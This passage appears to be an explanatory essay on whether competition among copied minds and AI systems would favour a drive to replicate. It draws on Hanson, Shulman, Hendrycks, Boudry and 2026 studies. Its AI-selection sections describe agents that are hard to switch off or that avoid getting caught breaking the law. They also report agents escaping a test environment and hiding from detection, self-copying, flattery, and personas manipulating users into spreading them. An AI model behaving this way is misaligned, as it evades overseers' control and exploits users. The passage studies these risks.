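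Hanson thinks this could happen within about a century, once computers are cheap enough, scans detailed enough and models of brain cells accurate enough. Ems could live and work in virtual reality without hunger, sickness or pain. They could also run faster or slower than a human brain, at a cost roughly proportional to their speed. That cost, mainly hardware rent, energy and cooling, would replace the cost of food and shelter.

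### Why copying drives wages down

Anyone with access to an em and a spare computer of the right kind could copy the em. The copy would have everything the original had at that moment, and their lives would then diverge. In the 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about having more people like herself around. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she will probably agree as long as she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. Otherwise, the copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages, because it can work from its first day. She therefore has reason to keep copying herself as long as lawyers earn comfortably more than their hardware costs. But every copy is another lawyer looking for work, so wages fall.

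Suppose an em costs 100 a month to run, 1,000 em lawyers earn 400 a month each, and the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples. Nearly all the lawyers refuse to make a copy that would earn less than 200, so they stop copying when there are 4,000 of them. One lawyer, who thinks life is worth living on 110, goes on making copies until there are about 13,200 lawyers and the wage is 110. If the others refuse to work for less than 200 and leave the profession, only she and her copies remain.

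In a human labour market, one person who accepts very low pay has little effect on wages, because she can fill only one job. With copying, the competent worker who will accept the least pay sets the wage for everyone. Hanson estimates that once engineers have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs, and found about 1,000 useful small changes to their minds, nearly all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. He calls these wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

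The conclusion depends on two assumptions, which Hanson states in a passage quoted in the economist Bryan Caplan's Econlib review. Enough ems must be willing to copy themselves, and they must not organise to avoid competing with each other. The first assumption is fairly easy to satisfy, since one willing lawyer is enough in the lawyer example. The second is more doubtful, because a thousand people could form a cartel more easily than a billion could. Governments might also limit copying.

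Wages have risen over the last few centuries while the population grew, so more workers don't always mean lower pay. Hanson argues that ems would be different because factories could produce them as fast as other equipment, whereas people can't have babies as fast as a modern economy can grow. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* sets out a simple growth model in which machines at first do only a few jobs and make people's other work more valuable, so wages rise. Later, machines can take over most jobs, and wages can fall. Hanson expects an em economy to double in size every few weeks, mainly because its workers could be manufactured.

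### Why a few lineages would do most of the work

Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members would be about as exceptional as today's Olympic champions and heads of state. He also expects billions of ems, perhaps trillions, so a leading clan could have many millions of members. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, firms could also copy a particularly successful team whole, as many times as they needed.

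Small differences in ability matter much more when wages are close to the cost of living. A human worker who produces 5 per cent less than her colleagues earns about 5 per cent less and still gets by. Suppose instead that two clans of copies compete for the same computers, and a month's work is worth 105 from a member of one and 100 from a member of the other. The better clan can pay up to 105 in rent, and once it bids that much, the other can't afford the computers it needs to exist. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, expects in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that copying will push up the price of computing until it meets falling wages, so that even a modest advantage lets one lineage displace the rest.

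Training adds to the advantage. A clan can train one member and then copy her, so it pays for a law degree once and spreads the cost over every lawyer it supplies. Hanson also thinks ems would prefer to deal with clans they already know, which would make it hard for new clans to get started. Early clans might also have a head start in experience.

Copying would also remove the extra pay that skilled people earn because they are scarce. If an excellent lawyer is as easy to copy as an average janitor, lawyers would cost little more to employ than janitors, so Hanson expects firms to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

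The figure of 1,000 clans is a guess, and Hanson also considers a world with many more. His 1994 essay mentions a reason for diversity: a large family of copies may think too much alike to do well at creative work. A firm that needs new ideas might hire a less productive clan because its ideas are different.

### Why adaptive behaviour would return

Maladaptive values persist in Hanson's "dream time" because people are wealthy and the world changes too fast for selection to keep up, but neither condition would hold for ems. At near-subsistence wages, a clan with expensive habits could not pay for its hardware, and copying would let populations turn over fast enough for selection to keep pace with a changing economy. In the 1994 essay, Hanson adds that copies receive their values directly from the original, so they are less influenced by other people's ideas. Culture would then counteract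 selection less than it does when children grow up among peers and television programmes.

*The Age of Em* predicts that ems will be more like farmers than like people in rich countries today. They would value work, order, honour and religion more, and leisure, travel and variety less. Hanson bases this partly on how people's values differ between rich and poor societies, and partly on which kinds of people are most productive now. The second basis is shaky because married and religious people may do well in today's jobs thanks to the support of a spouse or congregation, and it's unclear whether an em in virtual reality would benefit in the same way.

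Pro-natal values would probably not return with the rest. Raising a new mind from childhood takes years, while a copy of a trained adult can start work at once, so Hanson expects few em children. In 1994 he thought the wish for children might be the hardest human value to change, but also that children would be a poor investment for a lineage trying to grow. The later book lists parenting, along with art and sex, among the inclinations that might weaken. Adaptive behaviour among ems would therefore mean having many descendants by copying and raising hardly any children. If step five of the argument is right, it does not support the idea that selection brings back a love of family life.

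Hanson expects selection among ems to favour lineages that invest for the highest long-term return, not simply those that copy themselves most. Ems too reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, but so would those who made copies for their own sake and could not support them.

### Birth and copying compared

| | Human birth | Copying an em |
|---|---|---|
| Time per generation | 25 to 30 years | As long as it takes to build or free a computer |
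| Cost | Years of parents' time, plus schooling for each child | Hardware and energy, with training paid for once |
| Faithfulness of inheritance | Half of each parent's genes, plus whatever upbringing passes on | All memories, skills and values at the moment of copying |
| Retention | About 85 per cent among the Amish and the Haredim | Complete at first, then lower as the copy's experiences change it |
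| Source of variation | New mixtures of genes, different partners, peers, upbringing | Differences between the people scanned, small changes to the model, training, experience |
| Who decides | Usually the couple | The em, its clan, a lender, an employer or the owner of the hardware |

Speed makes the largest practical difference. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note that software can be copied exactly wherever hardware is available, so population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within part of one lifetime. They add that a deleted digital mind can be replaced immediately with a fully capable one, while humans need nine months to produce a helpless baby.

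Faithful copying makes it much easier for a lineage to meet the retention condition, under which reproduction multiplied by retention must exceed one. When copies keep their values almost perfectly, practically any lineage that more than replaces itself will grow. Suppose a lineage starts 101 copies for every 100 that stop, and 99.9 per cent of them keep its values. It grows by 0.9 per cent per generation, because 1.01 × 0.999 = 1.009, and doubles in about 77 generations. That would take more than 2,000 years with human generations of 28 years, but only eleven weeks if the lineage produces a new generation every day.

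However, exact copying doesn't stop a mind from changing between copyings. If each day's copies came from the previous day's, and 0.1 per cent changed their values each day, about 31 per cent would no longer hold the original values after a year, whereas the Amish lose about 15 per cent of their children over a generation. A clan can avoid this drift by always copying from the same saved state. Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience, so a clan would have to go back to earlier states anyway.

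Which values spread may depend most on who decides which ems are copied. If ems control their own copying, selection favours people who are willing to copy themselves into a life of hard work. If lenders or employers decide, it favours whatever traits they look for. Hanson suggested in 1994 that investors would seek out the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because they would be the most likely to repay. In a second review (Econlib, 2016), Caplan notes that Hanson often infers what ems will do from what humans usually do, and objects that if all ems are copied from a hand-picked few, employers could pick the most robot-like and uncomplaining workers. A clan could then be numerous for reasons that have little to do with its own wishes, just as chickens are numerous because people like to eat them.

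### Two lineages

In an invented example, one lineage starts with a single copy and doubles every month, while another starts with 1,000 copies and doubles every two months. A doubling time of one month is close to what Hanson expects for the em economy as a whole.

| Month | Faster lineage | Slower lineage | Faster lineage's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32,000 | 3% |
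| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024,000 | 51% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 32.8 million | 97% |

The faster lineage doubles its size relative to the slower one every two months. It can make up a thousandfold gap in ten doublings (2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024), or about 20 months. An insular human group that doubles every 20 years would take 200 years to match a constant population a thousand times its size.

The forecast for the em lineage is easier to trust than the one for the Amish, because the lineage would have to keep its habits for only 20 months rather than two centuries. But that would leave people little time to notice and respond, since the lineage would still be only 3 per cent of the total after ten months.

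### Groups of copies that act as one organism

Shulman thinks the lineage that would do best in such a competition is one whose members accept their own deletion. Human workers get tired, bored and distracted, and they have to sleep. A lineage of ems could save a member's state when she was most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done, freeing the computer for another. Shulman thinks this could raise output several-fold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The lineage could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the most successful and delete the rest.

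Shulman calls a group whose members sacrifice themselves in this way for its shared aims a superorganism, a term biologists use for ant colonies. Its members wouldn't live long enough for their values to change, which would solve the problem of retention. Because its members share the same aims, the group could also limit its copying. It could develop a better worker, supply fewer copies than the market would take, and keep the profit, while a lineage of self-interested copies would drive its own wages down. The usual argument that copying continues until wages reach subsistence would not hold for such a group, at least until a rival matched its improvements.

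People would have to be willing to live like this. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that the traveller dies. This is weak evidence that people would accept deletion for the benefit of another copy with the same past, because the survey concerned only a person's own continuation. But selection would need only a few people willing to accept it.

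Replying in *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that both species and human organisations share values closely on a small scale, within a body or a team, and much less on a large one. Copies that learn different jobs diverge, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If the group keeps returning to a single saved state, it loses much of what its members discover. Hanson also thinks that property rights and contracts would achieve most of what Shulman expects from shared values. For example, an em could agree before copying that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

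They disagree less about which values would spread than about how large the groups holding them would be. Hanson expects most ems at any one time to be short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, and he thinks ems would see the end of a spur as forgetting a few hours. In *Ems Like Alters?*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that ems will tend to adopt whatever attitudes make their clan most productive, including a casual attitude to ending lives if that helps. His objection about lost learning is strong for work that takes months to master, such as running a company, and weak for tasks that a copy can finish in an hour without learning anything worth keeping.

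### Where the argument weakens

Hardware limits how many ems there can be. In the illustration, the two lineages together grow from about 1,000 copies to more than two million in 20 months, and factories would have to build computers just as fast. Shulman and Bostrom expect growth to continue only until it runs into other limits, such as natural resources. Selection can continue even when computers are scarce. If their number is fixed and clans bid for them, the faster lineage can still expand by outbidding the slower one. Its share of the population would then rise while the total stayed the same, much as it would in a human population that had stopped growing.

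Selection also needs variation, and identical copies provide none. Competition between 1,000 clans might settle quickly and then slow down for lack of variation. In the illustration, the slower lineage makes up only 3 per cent of the population by month 30, which leaves little room for further change. The people first copied might also be a narrow sample. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, and in 1994 he suggested that many of the first ems could be cryonics patients, who had their bodies frozen in the hope of revival.

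After that, new values could arise only through ageing, experience, training or changes to the software. Hanson thought in 1994 that this would limit how fast values could evolve. Clans would have some reason to create variety, because they would benefit from training many copies in different ways and then working with the best. But that would mainly produce differences in skill, and new values might require deliberate changes to the mind.

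If owners can make such changes easily, inheritance no longer works as the argument requires. A lineage might make a billion copies, but its values would not spread if the owner of the hardware rewrote them each time. Hanson largely avoids this problem by assuming that brains will remain too poorly understood for more than limited changes. Shulman and Bostrom consider digital minds in general, including ones that people design, and expect owners to keep replacing old minds with the newest edition. A new edition need not descend from the mind it replaces. Selection then favours designs that sell well, and a mind's own wish to have descendants has little influence.

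Nobody has yet built an em, even of a small animal. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goal. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a roundworm and for adult fruit flies, and computer models reproduce some of the worm's behaviour. But nobody has recorded every signal from nearly all of any animal's neurons at once. The cost of tracing a neuron's connections has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, tracing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of larval zebrafish.

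Today's AI systems are not ems either. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An em would either remember the event or say that it could not. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people is even less a copy of any one of them, so it doesn't inherit a particular person's wants in the way Hanson's argument requires.

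Hanson assumed ems would come first because other kinds of AI were advancing slowly. In a talk about the book, he said researchers had told him their fields had covered only 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability in 20 years. At that pace, the full distance would take two to four centuries. AI has since advanced much faster than that, and much faster than brain emulation, so the order he assumed now looks unlikely.

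*Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), the abstract of an Oxford seminar, applies some of the argument to any software that could replace people in almost every job, whether or not it emulates a brain. Such software would be as easy to copy as an em, and competition would push the price of its work towards the cost of hardware. But its first version would have whatever aims its training gave it, and companies and their customers would decide how many copies to run, at least while they kept control of the hardware.

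## Would copied minds come to value replication itself?

Software that companies copy because it is useful could multiply very quickly without any wish to multiply. But if step five of the argument holds in full, selection should leave a world of minds that value having descendants, just as it is supposed to leave a world of people who value having children.

### Three reasons a lineage might multiply

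A mind might want copies of itself for their own sake, as many people want children. It might want them for what they can do, like Hanson's em lawyer, who has no strong feelings about copies but makes them as long as they earn enough to cover their costs. Or other people might copy it because it is useful to them, as farmers grow wheat.

| Why the lineage multiplies | Familiar counterpart | When copying stops | What spreads with the copies |
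|---|---|---|---|
| It wants copies for their own sake | Parents who love family life | When it can't support any more | The wish for copies |
| Copies help it reach another goal | Families who needed children to work | When more copies no longer help | Any goal that expansion serves |
| Others find it useful | Wheat | When they find something better | Whatever the users like, or fail to notice |

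Copying reflects a pro-natal value only if a lineage wants copies for their own sake. Lineages that copy themselves for other reasons can look the same for a long time, because they also grow, but they may behave differently when conditions change. When schools took children out of work, families that relied on their children's earnings lost one reason to have many. Similarly, a lineage that copies itself to earn money would stop once copies earned nothing. A lineage that wanted copies for their own sake would go on making as many as it could afford, even if they had nothing useful to do.

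### Hendrycks's premises

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the fullest case for expecting selection to shape AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI agents with selfish traits. He starts from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, resemblance between generations and different rates of spread among variants. Selection operates wherever all three hold, even among things that aren't alive.

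Hendrycks expects variation because there will probably be many AI agents. Armies, companies and private users will each want agents suited to their own purposes, and a mixed group often makes better decisions than a uniform one. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that the kind of variation matters too, because evolution works mostly through small, undirected changes, while engineers make large, deliberate ones and can foresee some of the results. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a language model that copies its own file makes a perfect copy, so it does not evolve.

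Hendrycks's version of the resemblance condition is easy to meet. Engineers can modify an earlier system, train a new one to imitate it, or reuse the same data and methods. He compares this with ideas, which have no chromosomes but persist because people imitate them. But a company can also imitate one useful feature of a rival's system and leave the rest. Boudry and Friederich argue that when developers share improvements this freely, lines of descent become tangled and selection weakens. A desire to replicate would then not spread just because it first appeared in a successful system.

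Hendrycks argues that systems will spread unequally as long as people adopt some more than others. Accuracy and low cost will help a system spread, but so might seeming more useful than it is. In his example, an agent that runs so much of a firm's daily work that switching it off would be disruptive is more likely to be running years later than one that is simple to switch off. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law also has an advantage over one told never to break it, because it has more options.

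Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a copy and its original. Cov is covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and E is the average over all individuals. The covariance term measures selection, and the E term measures how copying changes the trait.

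Suppose half of all AI systems are hard to switch off and leave 1.2 copies each, while the other half leave 0.8. The selection term is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the share of systems that are hard to switch off should rise from 50 to 60 per cent. If developers retrain one in six of those copies to accept being switched off, the copying term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−1/6) = −0.1, and the share stays at 50 per cent. This is the retention condition again, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. Lewontin's conditions ensure that selection has some effect on AI systems, but developers who deliberately choose and retrain them may have a larger one.

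Hendrycks's final premise is that evolution tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at others' expense, whether or not the individual intends it. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner, but no lion is trying to maximise its descendants. So even if all Hendrycks's premises are true, AI systems could spread by harming people without any system coming to want copies of itself.

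### Breeding and running wild

Boudry and Friederich think that the meaning of "natural selection" changes partway through this argument. Lewontin's conditions also hold for dog breeding, but many breeds of dog have become meek and obedient because breeders kept aggressive animals from reproducing. Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction. By that test AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to build, release and replace. The traits that spread are those the breeders want, though these can be dangerous, as some people breed dogs to fight and an army may want a lethal AI.

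Boudry and Friederich would call an AI selfish in the ordinary sense if its goals included its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, whatever its designers wanted. Such a goal comes close to a pro-natal value. They consider the objection that a clever system with this goal could work out how people were choosing between systems and hide the goal, but reply that the objection assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. This is a convincing answer to the claim that selection creates selfish goals, but such a goal could still appear by accident in training and then survive because the system conceals it.

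The dispute continued in 2026 in the journal PNAS, after the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned there about "evolvable AI". They distinguished "breeder" settings, which people control, from open "ecosystem" settings (Rana and Singh 2026, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*). Boudry answered that today's systems are far from the ecosystem setting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026, *Reply to Boudry*) maintain that breeding could go wrong too, because people can test only the outward behaviour of a complex system and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

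In a further reply, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts the point about outward behaviour but notes that dog breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. His stronger argument is that AI systems have nothing at stake in their own spread. A moth with deceptive wing markings is more likely to survive, so its genes become more common, but Boudry says a chatbot's success at deceiving someone makes no difference to how many copies of it there will be. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems trying to survive.

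Boudry's claim is too strong, because companies do keep some models and abandon others. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units of selection. Developers copy a model, modify it, train successors on its output or drop it. The training of any one model corresponds to an organism's growth. If flattery makes a chatbot popular, its maker has a reason to build a successor that also flatters, so a dishonest habit may spread. But it would spread because customers liked the product, as wheat spread because people liked bread, so the chatbot would not need to care about its own future.

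Selection could create an interest in replication if systems began copying themselves, with variation, outside human control. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous. They add that intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind competition. Boudry expects that drives like those of animals would take millions of generations to evolve, but Hendrycks points out that software could go through that many within one human lifetime.

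### Expansion as a means to any goal

An AI might also seek to survive and spread without any history of selection, because almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that still exists and has resources. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this idea, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Boudry, who argues there for taking selection more seriously, thinks the idea rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

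If the idea is right, there is less reason to expect selection to change values. A far-sighted mind that cares only about music would see that it could make more music later by first acquiring more hardware and copying itself. It would expand as eagerly as a mind that values copying itself for its own sake, so competition would not favour either.

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), begins from a similar argument, which he credits to Jessica Taylor. Suppose an AI with goals unlike ours controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent. Divide the people's share into 99 equal parts, each run by a group that gains influence as effectively as the AI does. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI on average, so people would keep about 99 per cent. The symmetry depends on every group being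 able to copy whatever strategy works for the AI, hence the name "strategy-stealing".

Selection would still favour full reinvestment, whatever the motive, as an invented example shows. Three lineages start with equal amounts of hardware, which doubles every month if the owner reinvests everything. One wants copies for their own sake. Another wants to make music but puts it off until it has grown. The third wants music now and spends enough on it that its hardware grows by only 90 per cent a month.

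| Month | Wants copies | Wants music, but waits | Wants music now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 20 | 42% | 42% | 15% |
| 40 | 47% | 47% | 6% |

Competition has removed most of the impatience but has not reduced the love of music among those who waited. Suppose growth then stops, with the two lineages owning equal amounts of hardware. The lineage that wants copies fills its hardware with them, while the patient music lovers give nine-tenths of theirs to music and run copies of themselves on the rest. Minds that love copies would outnumber the patient music lovers by ten to one, so counting minds would exaggerate how much power the wish for copies had gained. Numbers and influence can also differ among people, since a family can have many descendants and own very little.

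This result requires every lineage to plan far ahead, and human evolution could not depend on such planning. *Instrumental succession* (2026) describes reproduction as the final goal that natural selection built into humans, with other goals serving it. Few people seem to pursue that goal deliberately, so selection worked through desires, such as those for sex and status, that happened to produce descendants. Whether AI systems plan far ahead depends largely on how engineers train them. Selection would most strongly favour a direct desire for copies in short-sighted systems that could copy themselves.

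The symmetry can also fail for goals that people care about. Looking after people who are alive now takes a lot of resources, and nobody can put it off for 40 months. An AI that follows its owners' short-term wishes will sometimes have to pass up a better long-term plan, and people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Developers may find it easier to train an AI to pursue something they can count, such as profit or number of users, than human wellbeing, so the AI systems serving people's deeper goals might be less effective. A lineage that refuses to lie or steal also has fewer strategies available. Hendrycks makes the same point about agents that obey the law.

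In each of these cases, competition could change which values prevail, but it mostly favours freedom from costs and scruples. It would favour a desire for copies only if that desire came with patience.

### Selection among today's AI systems

Companies decide which models to train, release and retire, and their customers influence those decisions. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three ways AI systems improve. Developers may choose among existing variants, as in Darwin's account of evolution. They may also pass on what a system has learned to its successors, much as Lamarck thought parents hand down abilities acquired during their lives. Or agents may direct the changes themselves. The second and third ways can change a trait within a single generation, so one update could remove a habit that selection has spread over many generations.

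Users also exert selection on AI assistants. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users whose assistants play games of cooperation with each other. Users whose assistants do badly tend to copy the model and general instructions of more successful users, so an assistant spreads because people want the results it gets for others. The simulation can show which behaviour imitation favours, but not how quickly that behaviour would spread in real markets.

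*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in selection without any such judgement by a person. The researchers gave 20 agents, all running the same Claude model, slightly different written instructions and the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. Another charged them one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Bankrupt agents dropped out, and each was replaced by an agent whose instructions were a reworded copy of those of one of the five most profitable agents. In a control version, two agents dropped out at random each round, and the agents whose instructions were copied were also chosen at random. The researchers ran each version ten times.

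| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founders with descendants at the end, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The average agent in the second market, using 309 tokens, lost 209 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth. Agents that worked through the problem ran out of money, while those that gave a number straight away lasted longer. By the end, the instructions included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. Wrong answers were not rewarded, but accuracy collapsed because careful work and long answers go together in this model, with a correlation of 0.82 across 1,751 agents.

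The random version was a sensible precaution, because rewording alone might have pushed the instructions in some direction. Accuracy rose in that version, though not by enough to rule out chance, and the fall in the token market was far larger than anything rewording produced. The agents had no memory and never learned the market's rules or how they had done, so they couldn't have been scheming. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the result resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks describes, even though no agent was pursuing its own interest.

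This is good evidence that selection can spread harmful behaviour among AI agents, but it shows no sign that the agents wanted to be copied. The researchers built the copying rule themselves, used one model and one kind of task, and let the agents interact only through the competition. In a real market, most customers would stop paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten. The danger is greater where customers can't or don't check the answers.

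Developers could also pass on traits without knowing it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those lists, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes showed the same preference, answering a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

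The effect appeared reliably in several of OpenAI's models, and researchers also found it in smaller models from other companies. This matters for selection because developers can't remove a trait from training data if they can't see it there. In terms of the Price equation, retraining might offset selection less than developers suppose. But the 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If that is correct, the effect may not arise with other methods. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its procedure, which makes the effect harder to study in its models. A wish for descendants is also very different from a fondness for cats, so the effect may not extend to it.

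Müller and colleagues report that some present systems can copy themselves in tests, and in some cases have done so without an explicit instruction. This doesn't show that the systems value copying. A reader of Boudry's essay cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The reader says the agents set up many short-lived working environments to avoid detection, and calls this a strategy of self-preservation and replication. Even on that reading, the copies were a means of completing the agents' task. Another reader expects that agents will soon keep a consistent identity and goals for long periods. That would make Boudry's picture of systems that simply wait for instructions out of date, but persistence alone would not make agents want to copy themselves.

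The nearest thing to a wish for copies has come from chatbot personas, the characters that chatbots take on in long conversations. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes personas that persuade users to help them, including by "awakening" more personas of the same kind. She calls them Spiral Personas because many are preoccupied with spirals. She thinks most of the cases she has seen are parasitic, although many did the user no net harm.

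According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, personas began to organise a project with their user in about 30 per cent of cases. Some users wrote "spores", collections of text that let a persona from one model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, reappear in another, such as Claude. Others set up websites and online groups or published manifestos. The 30 per cent is a share of known cases, so it doesn't show how common such personas are among all chatbot users.

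A persona of this kind is a pattern of text that people carry from one conversation to another, while the underlying model stays the same. It therefore spreads between users much as a fashion for small families spreads between colleagues, without children or copied hardware. The model's maker can also interrupt the spread, because the copied text, or spore, works only if the next model adopts the persona.

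*Persona Parasitology* distinguishes a persona's intentions from what makes its pattern spread. A persona might sincerely want peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting its users. Users may also save a persona because they are fond of it, whether or not it asked them to. Boudry would probably say that a persona asking for more of its kind only appears to want them, as he says of a chatbot that professes undying love. Selection would still favour such personas if their asking led people to make more copies. Researchers could test this by comparing the spread of personas that ask for copies with that of otherwise similar personas that don't.

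## Could selection for replication be prevented, and should it be?

Selection favours replication only while lineages are free to compete, so people who dislike the likely winners could try to restrict competition. History gives them little reason to expect success. Farming fed more people from the same land than foraging did, so farmers outnumbered foragers and took their territory, even though early farmers were worse nourished and caught more diseases. The AI governance researcher Assadi uses this case in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* to explain what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

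He thinks three things could prevent one: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. Anyone who believes that nothing else could do so can work out a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

Each probability assumes that the remedies before it have failed. Someone who gives each remedy an even chance of working should put the probability at 12.5 per cent or more, ignoring the chance that humanity dies out first. To get it below 1 per cent, they would have to give each remedy about a 78 per cent chance. The result is a minimum because a world government might exist and still not limit competition.

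### Ways out that nobody has to enforce

Wei Dai drew up a longer list in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a post on the forum LessWrong that responds to Hanson's forecast of subsistence incomes. Two of his six scenarios are a world government and strong defence. The other four need no one in charge:

- **Growth without limit.** Physics may allow more growth than we think. Hanson replied that he can't rule this out, but that the best estimate has to use today's physics.
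- **Ideas that compete with children.** Ideas that divert people from having families might keep ahead of genes that resist them. This describes rich countries today. But an idea that leads people to have many children and teach it to them has an advantage too, as the Amish show.
- **Machines instead of people.** A nation that spends too much on raising people and too little on machines might lose power to its rivals. Hanson rejected this and told Dai to study growth theory. It would in any case be a weak defence against copying, because a new em is itself a piece of capital equipment.
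- **Disasters.** War or disease might keep cutting the population. The survivors would live above subsistence, at the cost of everyone who died.

None of these is something people could plan around, except perhaps the spread of ideas.

### A single authority

In *What is a singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. He argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable among many independent powers, but that a singleton could also be bad or neutral.

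A singleton could cap the number of births or copies only if it could use force everywhere, which no world body can do now. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear power from a country that seems to be building a bomb, but it can't compel the country to stop. Assadi describes two ways such a power could arise. National elites might gradually give up power to global institutions, or one country might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 to about 15 per cent with the industrial revolution, and he suggests that a similar jump could take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95.

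The authority would also have to detect violations. In a Gizmodo interview about minimum wages for ems, Hanson said that the further the legal wage was above the market wage, the more eagerly business people would evade it with hidden copies of themselves, and that stopping them might take draconian enforcement. His essay *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* describes how totalitarian governments carry out such enforcement. They control schools and the news media, plant spies, and house people so densely that many others hear whatever they say. They then have to watch their own officials even more closely. Hanson thinks these burdens have caused many such governments to lose to outside competitors.

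A singleton would have no outside competitors, so it could accept the disadvantages of preventing selection for as long as it liked. That would make it effective against selection, but also dangerous. Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states last only if they solve the problem of succession, which is hard because keeping up with rivals requires them to expose future leaders to demoralising outside influences. A world government would have no rivals, and Caplan considers any movement towards one the great political danger.

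One reader of Dai's list is more hopeful, and thinks a society could contain runaway reproduction much as the human body does. Most cells in the body can divide, but chemical signals limit their division, and the immune system kills most of the cells that don't respond. The reader thinks a society could do the same if it added controls faster than lineages found ways around them. But bodies do get cancer, and their controls have to work for only some decades. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can still support life.

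### Agreements among many powers

People sometimes manage a shared resource without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Governments have also cooperated to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

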